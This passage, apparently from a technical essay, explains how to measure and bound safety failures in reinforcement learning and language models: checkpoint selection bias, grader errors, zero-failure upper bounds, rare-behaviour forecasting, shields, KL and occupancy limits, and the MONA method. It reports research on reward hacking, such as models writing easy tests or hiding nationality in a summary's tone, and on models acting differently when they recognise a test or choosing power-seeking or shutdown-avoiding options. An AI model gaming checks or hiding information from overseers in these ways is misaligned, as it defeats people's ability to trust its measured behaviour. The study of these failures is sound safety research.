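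The team conceded part of the criticism. Adaptive testing has the same problem, since a developer can keep revising a model until its best testers stop finding faults. The team had not kept any tests completely separate until the end, although it gave less weight to tests that had strongly influenced training. One member also defended testing many snapshots, arguing that a model with hidden goals would probably have made a mistake at some stage of its development, so a series of clean snapshots is better evidence than one clean final model.

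The criticism applies more strongly to the findings on compliance with harmful requests than to those on deception. According to the card, as quoted by Gruber (2025), none of the tested snapshots showed significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals. If they all passed, the developer could not have chosen a passing snapshot over a failing one, but it is still uncertain whether the tests could have detected deception at all. On compliance with harmful requests, early versions failed and later training targeted the failures, so a test that had played no part in the training would add much more evidence than another pass on the old tests.

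An outside test can avoid this kind of selection but still be run on a different checkpoint from the one released. According to *notes on claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post that quotes the system card, Anthropic hired the evaluation company Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot for sabotage. Apollo's findings are direct evidence about that snapshot. Applying them to the released model, whether they are reassuring or worrying, requires an argument about what changed in between.

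### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to fix the selection rule before looking at the safety results. The rule should specify the eligible checkpoints, the data and score used to compare them, and how to break ties, and it should apply to every arm. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, chose the checkpoint with the highest validation success for its own method and all the baselines, and kept the final benchmarks for reporting. In a safety study, researchers could choose the checkpoint by honest task performance and then measure its hack rate, so that the reported rate describes the checkpoint a user would plausibly want.

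Choosing the checkpoint after seeing the results can hide a late failure. *Credit Where It Matters* points out that a baseline that deteriorates can still be represented by an earlier, better checkpoint. If a mitigation is meant to prevent hacking late in training, the comparison also needs results from a fixed late step.

If researchers choose a checkpoint by its safety score, they should measure it again. In the opening example, 1,000 new rollouts would give an expected rate of 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, even if the first measurement was low by chance. The new rollouts should use new tasks where possible, because the checkpoint may have scored well partly because it happened to suit the old ones. Repeating the old tasks corrects only for chance in the model's sampling. If the researchers chose a *run* for its low hack rate, new rollouts give an accurate rate for that model,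 but a claim about the training recipe needs new training runs.

A test is no longer fresh once someone acts on its results. If a developer runs a final test, sees a failure, retrains the model and runs the same test again, the test has become part of the selection process and the developer needs a new one. Even an unused test can't show whether a model behaves well only when it recognises that someone is testing it.

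Publishing results from the whole training run lets readers check the choice of checkpoint. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development items, chose step 100, and only then ran the final evaluation on 945 other items. It also reported the results for every checkpoint. A full hack-rate curve shows whether the selected checkpoint is part of a stable low stretch or is a single dip to 2.5% between neighbours at 5% and 6%. Since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, an isolated dip of that size is probably noise.

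## How failures are counted and what zero failures shows

Even when researchers choose a checkpoint in advance and test it on fresh tasks, the reported failure rate depends on what they count as a failure and how they combine the counts. Safe RL researchers usually report the mean constraint cost, which can hide rare but severe violations.

The invented table below compares two training methods under a cost limit of 25 per episode. Each method has five runs, and each run's final policy is tested for 100 episodes. In every run of method A, 80 episodes have a cost of 20 and the other 20 have a cost of 30. In four runs of method B, every episode has a cost of 10. In B's fifth run, 90 episodes have a cost of 10 and the other ten have a cost of 400.

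| Measure | Method A | Method B | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 22 | 17.8 | B |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 20% | 2% | B |
| Largest cost in one episode | 30 | 400 | A |
| Mean cost of the worst run | 22 | 49 | A |
| Episodes over the limit during training | 3,000 | 12,000 | A |

Both methods pass on mean cost, and B looks better by that measure, even though one of its five policies averages almost twice the limit. A tenth of that policy's episodes cost 16 times the limit.

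The right measure depends on how harm grows with cost. If each unit of cost does the same damage, such as wear on a joint, the mean is appropriate. If an episode with a cost of 400 destroys the robot, the share of episodes above a stated cost matters more. The worst run matters to anyone who plans to train only once. Violations during training matter when the training uses a physical robot, but in a simulator they do no physical harm. Tomilin and colleagues report training violations on the CRAX benchmark separately from the cost of the final policy.

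The largest violation is a useful warning, but it tends to grow with the number of test episodes. If one episode in 500 is severe, 100 episodes have an 18% chance of including one, and 1,000 episodes have an 86% chance. Comparing largest violations therefore requires equal numbers of episodes.

The cost signal can also hide how severe a violation is. CRAX's speed cost is the same for a step slightly over the limit as for one at double the limit, but its height cost grows as the robot rises further above the permitted level.

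### Graders and reporting rules

In language-model experiments, a *grader* decides which rollouts count as failures. The grader may be a program, another model or a person, and it makes mistakes. If the true hack rate is $p$, the grader catches a share $s$ of the hacks, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest rollouts, the expected measured rate is

$$m=ps+(1-p)f$$

If the model hacks in $p=1\%$ of episodes, and the grader catches $s=80\%$ of those and wrongly flags $f=2\%$ of the rest, the measured rate is 2.8%. A mitigation that eliminated hacking would lower it only to 2.0%, so a complete success would look like a reduction of about a quarter. Missed hacks are more dangerous than false alarms, because if the grader cannot recognise a new kind of hack, $s$ is zero for that kind, and the model can use it constantly without raising the measured rate.

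Researchers also have to decide what the grader sees, what to do with crashed rollouts and how to combine the results. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) use the term *reporting rule* for the procedure that turns the recorded evidence into a score. They audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts next to the main score. Most often, the software dropped these rollouts without showing a count.

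Suppose that in a test of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are hacks and another 100 crash. Counting the crashes as honest gives a hack rate of 5%. Excluding them gives 5.6%. If every crashed rollout was a hack, the rate is 15%. Hacking may cause some of the crashes, because a model that tampers with its test files may well break the software that runs the test.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a *rollout card* with each result. The card preserves the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the files it produced, the timing, and any failures. It also lists each reporting rule and includes a *drops manifest*, which records what the score left out. Another researcher can then apply a different rule to the same rollouts without running the agent again.

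To show how much the reporting rule can matter, they re-graded outputs that other groups had published. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if a pass meant beating the median entry and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal, a difference of 20.9 percentage points.

Those two definitions are likely to give different numbers, so this case mainly shows why a paper must state its definition. The result for τ-bench, a test of tool use, is more worrying. Graders can reasonably check either the final state of a database or the agent's tool calls, but the choice changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two simpler benchmarks, where the model gives a single answer, the choice of grading rule changed scores by at most 1 point.

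One re-analysis covered 4,855 agent responses that the GAP benchmark had classed as safe because of their text. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent also made a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of those cases it had refused the request in writing. A grader that read only the text would have missed all 1,002. The check was possible because the published files happened to include the tool calls.

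Rollout cards let readers find out how much of a difference between two papers' results comes from the rules for counting failures. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards cannot stop researchers from choosing a flattering measure. Privacy or licensing may also prevent full publication.

### When no failure appears

A test with no failures gives a measured rate of zero, and the usual standard error is then zero too, so it is no guide to how high the true rate could be. To find an upper bound, suppose that each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$. The chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

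$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were higher than $p_u$, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so $0.05^{1/n}\approx e^{-3/n}$, which is close to $1-3/n$ when $n$ is large. The bound is then about $3/n$, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30. The table shows that the approximation is less accurate for smaller samples.

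| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

If one checkpoint produces no hacks in 300 independent rollouts, its hack rate is probably below about 1%. If researchers do five training runs and find no hacks in 300 rollouts from each, the average hack rate of those five models is probably below about 0.2%. But for a claim about the training recipe, each run is one trial, and 0 failures in 5 runs is consistent with up to 45% of runs learning to hack. At that rate, all five runs would still be clean about 5% of the time.

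Ten clean runs lower the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that fail to 26%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. More rollouts from the same five runs would only make it more certain that each of those five is clean. A model that hacks in 0.5% of rollouts has a 22% chance of producing no hacks in 300 rollouts, so a paper that reports "no failing runs" should state the hack rate at which it counts a run as failing.

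These bounds are upper limits on failure rates, and they can mislead readers who treat them as estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds gives an even more pessimistic result. Suppose 300 rollouts show none of ten kinds of failure. Adding the ten separate 1% bounds would give a bound of 10% on the total failure rate. But because none of the 300 rollouts had a failure of any of these kinds, the direct bound on the total is 1%.

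Bayesian statisticians prefer to start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for priors that use everything already known, because priors meant to be neutral can conflict. After five runs with no failures, a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, gives an expected rate of 14%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 8%. Results from similar recipes could supply a better prior, but for a new mitigation people may disagree about which recipes are similar. The upper bound avoids that disagreement, so it is worth reporting even alongside a Bayesian estimate.

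### What can break the calculation

The formula requires independent trials. Three hundred rollouts might consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and a model that finds no loophole in a task on its first attempt may be unlikely to find one on the next nine. If all ten attempts at a task always have the same outcome, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. For partial dependence, a common approximation is

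$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $k=10$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 300 rollouts are worth about 55, and the bound is 5.3%. A test with no failures cannot supply an estimate of $\rho$, because every outcome is the same. Researchers have to take it from an arm that does fail, or make the cautious assumption that each task is one trial.

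Many trials on different prompts can still miss failures that are rare on each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

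An automatic judge scored these answers, and its errors also accumulate over 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would, on average, flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms are usually rarer than that, but the 74% could still be somewhat too high.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original request to 28% for the rewording with the highest estimate. Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference,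 but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that results carry over only for cues that were present in testing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to avoid running that many by measuring each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. They can measure this even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. They can choose one harmful answer and calculate how likely the model is to write it, without waiting for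 it to appear.

The method then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $a\psi+b$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this pattern for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. The riskiest of $n$ prompts should lie roughly where that share is $1/n$, which gives

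$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-4}$. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 prompts might include none with a probability close to that.

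Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

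If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A typical forecast is therefore good, but some are very poor, and the method gives no error bars to tell them apart. The fit depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

The average error was lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a smaller experiment that sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, which tell a model what role to play, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the smaller set had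 exceeded 50%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may be a poor guide to what an agent does in an open-ended task.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for new purposes. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones assumes that the straight line continues much further.

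The probability of one chosen answer is also an imperfect substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues address this with *importance sampling*. They modify the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample $k$ answers from this altered model $q$, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

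Here $h$ is 1 if the judge considers answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each appearance then counts as one thousandth of a failure. The answer should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, which gives the correct estimate of about 0.05/500, or 0.01%. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no failures.

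In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces. They then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already in the test set, which are easier to forecast than entirely new requests.

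Both methods forecast how one finished model would behave on more prompts, not what another training run would produce, so they cannot replace the 59 clean runs.

### High-confidence tests of one policy

If a policy's measured cost is just under the limit, its true cost could easily be over it. To account for this, researchers running a high-confidence test fix the limit and an acceptable chance of error, $\delta$, in advance. They approve the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its true cost is below the limit.

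Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built such a test into an RL algorithm. The algorithm takes recorded episodes from an existing policy, uses one fifth of them to find a promising new policy, and tests that policy once on the rest. It returns the new policy only if the lower confidence bound on that policy's performance is at least as high as a user-chosen baseline. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The probability that it returns a policy worse than the baseline is at most $\delta$.

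The new policy does not have to run during this test. The algorithm reweights the old episodes by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes how to turn such weighted results into a lower confidence bound. If the two policies differ a lot, a few episodes get very large weights and the bound becomes too loose to justify approving any policy.

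The guarantee is exact only with a conservative bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In a simulation with an allowed error rate of 5%, that bound produced no errors in 100,000 trials, so it required much more data than necessary. A bootstrap bound had an error rate close to 5% and allowed improvements to be approved with less data, but its guarantee is approximate. On a standard control task, the algorithm approved a policy worse than the baseline in less than 0.6% of cases with every type of bound tested. All the guarantees hold only if the environment doesn't change after the data are collected.

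Each further test adds to the risk of error. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one wrong approval in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after twenty, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to harms other than low reward. The user supplies a measure $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

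$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

One experiment used simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with the requirement that a new dosing policy must not increase low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. An algorithm constrained to meet the requirement never did in 200 trials, and it found improved policies with one to five months of data. By the zero-failure formula, its error rate in that simulation is below about 1.5%. Some of those trials were safe only because the algorithm kept the existing policy.

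The guarantee means that at most 5% of uses should end with an unsafe policy, but the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose developers use the algorithm 1,000 times, and 900 of the candidate policies are unsafe. If the test wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe candidates, 45 of them pass. If it also approves 30 of the 100 safe candidates, 45 of the 75 approved policies are unsafe, or 60%. The guarantee still holds, because only 4.5% of the 1,000 uses ended with an unsafe policy. A high-confidence test therefore works best when most candidates are already safe.

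The constraint in the insulin experiment applies to an average, so a policy with rare but severe episodes, like method B in the opening table, could pass. Users can avoid this by defining the measure as 1 for any episode with a severe failure and 0 otherwise, though testing for rare failures then requires much more data. The guarantee covers only the policy that passed. Any further training produces a new policy that needs fresh data and another test, unless the environment's design rules out the failure for every policy.

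## Bounds that hold at any training budget

A *structural bound* is a limit on unsafe behaviour that follows from the system's design and holds for a whole class of policies. If $U(\pi)$ measures how often policy $\pi$ fails and $\Pi$ is the class, the claim is

$$U(\pi)\le B\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Training matters only because it determines whether the resulting policy belongs to $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains every policy that training could produce, the bound $B$ doesn't depend on the number of seeds, the length of the runs or the choice of checkpoint, even if a developer releases the checkpoint with the highest reward.

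| | Point estimate | Confidence bound on one policy | Structural bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | The runs and checkpoints tested | One policy, on tasks like those in the test | Every policy in the class |
| Assumes | Representative tasks and an accurate grader | The same, plus independent trials and a policy fixed in advance | True premises about the environment, reward or reference model, and a correct proof |
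| After more training | Needs a new measurement | Needs a new test | Still holds if the policy is in the class |
| Fails through | Chance, selection or hacking that starts later | An unlucky sample or a change in the tasks | A false premise, a limit too high to matter, or a harm that $U$ leaves out |

Wahi gives one general version. Suppose a policy at distance $d$ from the starting model can have a proxy reward at most $\varepsilon(d)$ above its true reward, where $\varepsilon$ never decreases with distance. If no policy in the class is further away than $D$, none can have a gap above $\varepsilon(D)$, whatever the training algorithm finds. Applying this bound requires knowing $\varepsilon$. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=1$ is always valid but uninformative.

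### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* checks each action before it reaches the environment and replaces any action it doesn't permit. Deciding what to permit is difficult because an action can make an accident unavoidable well before it happens. For example, a drone climbing fast may be below the ceiling but unable to stop in time.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a backup controller. They start from a small *base set* of states in which a simple controller can provably keep the system forever. They then train a backup controller to bring the system into the base set quickly. A state counts as recoverable if a simulation of the backup controller reaches the base set within a fixed time without leaving the safe region. The shield takes the action $\pi(x)$ that the policy proposes in state $x$ and applies the nearest permitted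 action:

$$u=\arg\min_{v\in K(x)}\lVert v-\pi(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $K(x)$ is the set of permitted actions, those that keep the system recoverable. In a recoverable state, this set includes the backup controller's action, so it is never empty. Any permitted action leads to another recoverable state, where the same argument applies. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in the safe region, whatever the policy's weights.

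The theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that the base set is safe, and that every starting state is recoverable. The controller must also act often enough that safety checks at each step cover the time between steps. The backup controller does not need to be proven safe. If it is poorly trained, fewer states count as recoverable and the shield becomes more restrictive, but the guarantee still holds as long as every starting state remains recoverable.

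Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows a lane and a simulated drone that flies a loop under a 3-metre ceiling. In both tasks, the path to follow leaves the safe region by design. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Safe episodes, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with learned backup controller | 100% | 100% |
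| High penalty for violations, no shield | 100% | 99.9% |
| Model predictive shielding, an earlier method | 97.8% | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Reward with an adjustable cost penalty | 30.0% | 58.6% |

On the vehicle task, neither the new shield nor the high penalty produced a violation in ten runs, but the two methods support different safety claims. Ten clean runs are consistent with up to 26% of runs producing an unsafe policy. The penalty method has no other support, and it produced some violations on the drone task. The shield also has a theorem that covers runs beyond the ten tested, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

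The safety comes from the shield, not from what the policy learned. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the trained drone policies, the drone broke the safety limit in every episode. When they trained policies without the shield and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the drone followed its path 41–45% less accurately. A safety claim for this method therefore has to describe the policy and shield together, since anyone who copies only the network's weights gets an unsafe policy.

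### Penalising divergence from a reference model

Nobody can list the permitted outputs of a language model in the same way. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from which RL started. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model has no divergence from itself, so its score is just its average reward. Suppose that rewards span a range $R$ from lowest to highest, and that a trained policy scores at least as well as the reference model on $J$. Then

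$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\le R\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{R}{\beta}$$

This also limits how often the policy can produce any particular harmful event. Sorting all possible outputs into "event" and "no event" cannot increase the divergence between two models. If the event has probability $p$ under the reference model and $q$ under the trained policy, then

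$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\frac{R}{\beta}$$

With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the right-hand side is 2. If the reference model produces the event in 0.01% of outputs, the inequality allows the trained policy to produce it in up to about 28%.

A much tighter limit applies to the policy that maximises $J$ exactly. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

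$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The numerator is at most $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, so no output can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely. In the example this factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the event's rate is at most 0.074%.

The limit depends heavily on the class of policies it covers. The 0.074% limit applies to a single ideal policy, which real training only approaches. The 28% limit applies to every checkpoint whose average reward, minus the penalty, is at least the reference model's average reward. Researchers can measure whether a checkpoint meets this condition, subject to sampling error. The 28% limit is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the reference model always earned the minimum reward and the trained policy always earned the maximum, which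 cannot both be true at a divergence of only 2. A more careful calculation over all possible rewards in the range lowers the limit to about 9%, which is still more than 100 times the limit for the ideal policy.

Neither formula limits the rate if the penalty is too weak, because both allow 100% once $R/\beta$ reaches $\log(1/p)$. In this example, that happens when $\beta$ falls to about 0.11. Both formulas also need the total divergence for the whole output. If a developer penalises the average per token instead, an answer of 1,000 tokens can diverge a thousand times as much for the same penalty.

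The 0.01% rate is also an assumption. To show with 95% confidence that the reference model's rate is no higher, researchers would need about 30,000 independent outputs without the event, sampled from the situations the agent will face. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that a policy can stay close to a reference model that imitates people while behaving very differently from those people. An agent might wait for an unprecedented situation, in which the reference model poorly predicts what people would do, and then act in ways they never would. The KL bound would still hold, but the reference model's rate of harmful behaviour in the new situation may be far above 0.01%.

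For agents that act over many steps, the limit on the ideal policy also depends on randomness in the environment. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) considers tasks of $H$ steps with rewards of at most 1 per step. If each action has a predictable result, the factor is $e^{H/\beta}$. This covers a model writing text, because choosing a token just adds it to the text, but not an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably.

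The ideal policy adjusts each action's probability according to the expected future reward. When results are predictable, the expectations at successive steps cancel, and only the total reward matters. Chance prevents this cancellation. Multiplying together the largest possible changes at each step still gives a valid limit, but that limit grows as $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ in an earlier analysis cited by Liu. With ten steps and $\beta=10$, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 60,000.

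Liu proves a better limit for tasks with random transitions. If an event has probability $q$ under the ideal policy, its probability under the reference model is at least $e^{-c_1H/\beta}q^{\,1+c_2H/\beta}$, where $H$ is an effective length set by the discount factor and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If both constants were 1 and $H/\beta$ were 2, an event with a rate of 0.01% under the reference model could have a rate of up to about 9% under the ideal policy, compared with 0.074% if the exponent on $q$ were 1.

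### Limiting the states a policy visits

Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a long episode. Suppose a car on a cliff road makes a fatal turn with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step, and training raises this to 1 in 1,000. The divergence at each step is only 0.0036, but the chance of a crash within 1,000 steps rises from 1% to 63%. The total divergence over the episode is about 2.3, so a limit on the total would detect the change, while a limit on the average per step could miss it.

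Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (2024) that there are tasks in which a policy with almost no average action divergence from a safe policy loses nearly all the true reward, while any optimal policy has to diverge a great deal. They propose limiting the change in *occupancy* instead. A policy's occupancy $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted.

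If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's average reward is the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The difference in average reward between two policies therefore satisfies

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{safe}})|\le\sum_{s,a}|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)|$$

The limit holds for every reward function in that range, including a true objective that nobody has written down. It can be halved, because each policy's shares add up to 1, so more time in some states means less in others. For example, if the sum on the right is 0.1, the policy can spend at most 5 percentage points more of its time in harmful states than the safe policy does, whichever states those are.

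This works well for lasting harm, such as a car lying at the bottom of a cliff, but poorly for brief events. A harmful action that lasts one step in a 1,000-step episode takes up roughly 0.1% of the time, so an allowance of 5 points would let it happen in every episode.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a tomato-watering robot that can exploit a flawed reward by going to a sprinkler. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the safe policy than the desired policy is when distance is measured by action probabilities, but farther from it when distance is measured by occupancy. In their experiments, occupancy divergence also predicted reward hacking much more accurately than action divergence did. Although the inequality is exact, their training algorithm only penalises the divergence and estimates it with a neural network, so testing is still needed to show whether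 a trained policy meets a stated limit.

Karwowski and colleagues use occupancy to decide when training should stop. Their *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* treats each policy's occupancy as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function as a direction in the same space. If the true reward's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, and $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, training initially moves in the proxy's direction and increases both rewards. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and further training may reduce the true reward.

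If the path has turned by an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward is at most $\varphi+\theta$. The true reward cannot fall while this sum is at most 90 degrees. With $\theta=30$ degrees, training can safely continue until the path has turned by 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that $\varphi$ never decreases along the path of steepest improvement, so training under this rule stops at the last point where safety is provable. The rule determines the training budget, and the guarantee covers every policy up to that point.

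The difficulty is knowing the angle $\theta$. A commenter on the researchers' summary objected that real proxies often fail completely in new conditions, citing a reward for dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that their angle weights all states and actions equally, so two rewards can agree on familiar behaviour and still be far apart. The theorem remains correct, but agreement on familiar behaviour is not enough to establish a small angle. The researchers also acknowledge that following the rule can sacrifice a lot of reward and that the occupancy and the angle take a lot of computation to calculate. Another commenter noted that training a language model is probably very different from following the steepest path through this space.

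### Removing the reward for a hack

MONA, the training method that Heath later tried with learned approval, limits what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which requires at least two steps, with no single step sufficient alone. For example, a model might write very easy tests in its first step and then write bad code that passes them in its second.

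Ordinary RL gives the first step credit for the reward that follows the second, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big]$$

The approval score $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Planning can still earn reward, but only if the overseer can see in advance why the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action, because its objective doesn't include them.

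In the coding task, a language model was trained with each method, using ten seeds. Ordinary RL produced higher measured reward but worse code, according to separate tests the model had not written. The MONA models also tried the multi-step hack during training, but training did not reinforce it.

In a second task, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide on the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary when trained with ordinary RL, but not when trained with MONA, which gave accuracy close to the best possible without nationality.

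The result depends on how the approval score is built. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval score for the summary. The hack returned, because a summary that hinted at nationality led the frozen copy to make decisions that scored higher. The agent was still training on one step at a time, but the score for that step now included the later outcome.

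Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't guarantee the absence of multi-step hacking. A model could have learned such behaviour before RL or generalise it from something else. MONA also doesn't address single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem therefore supports a claim about what training encourages at any budget, but it doesn't quantify the hack rate.

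### Why a better proxy is not enough

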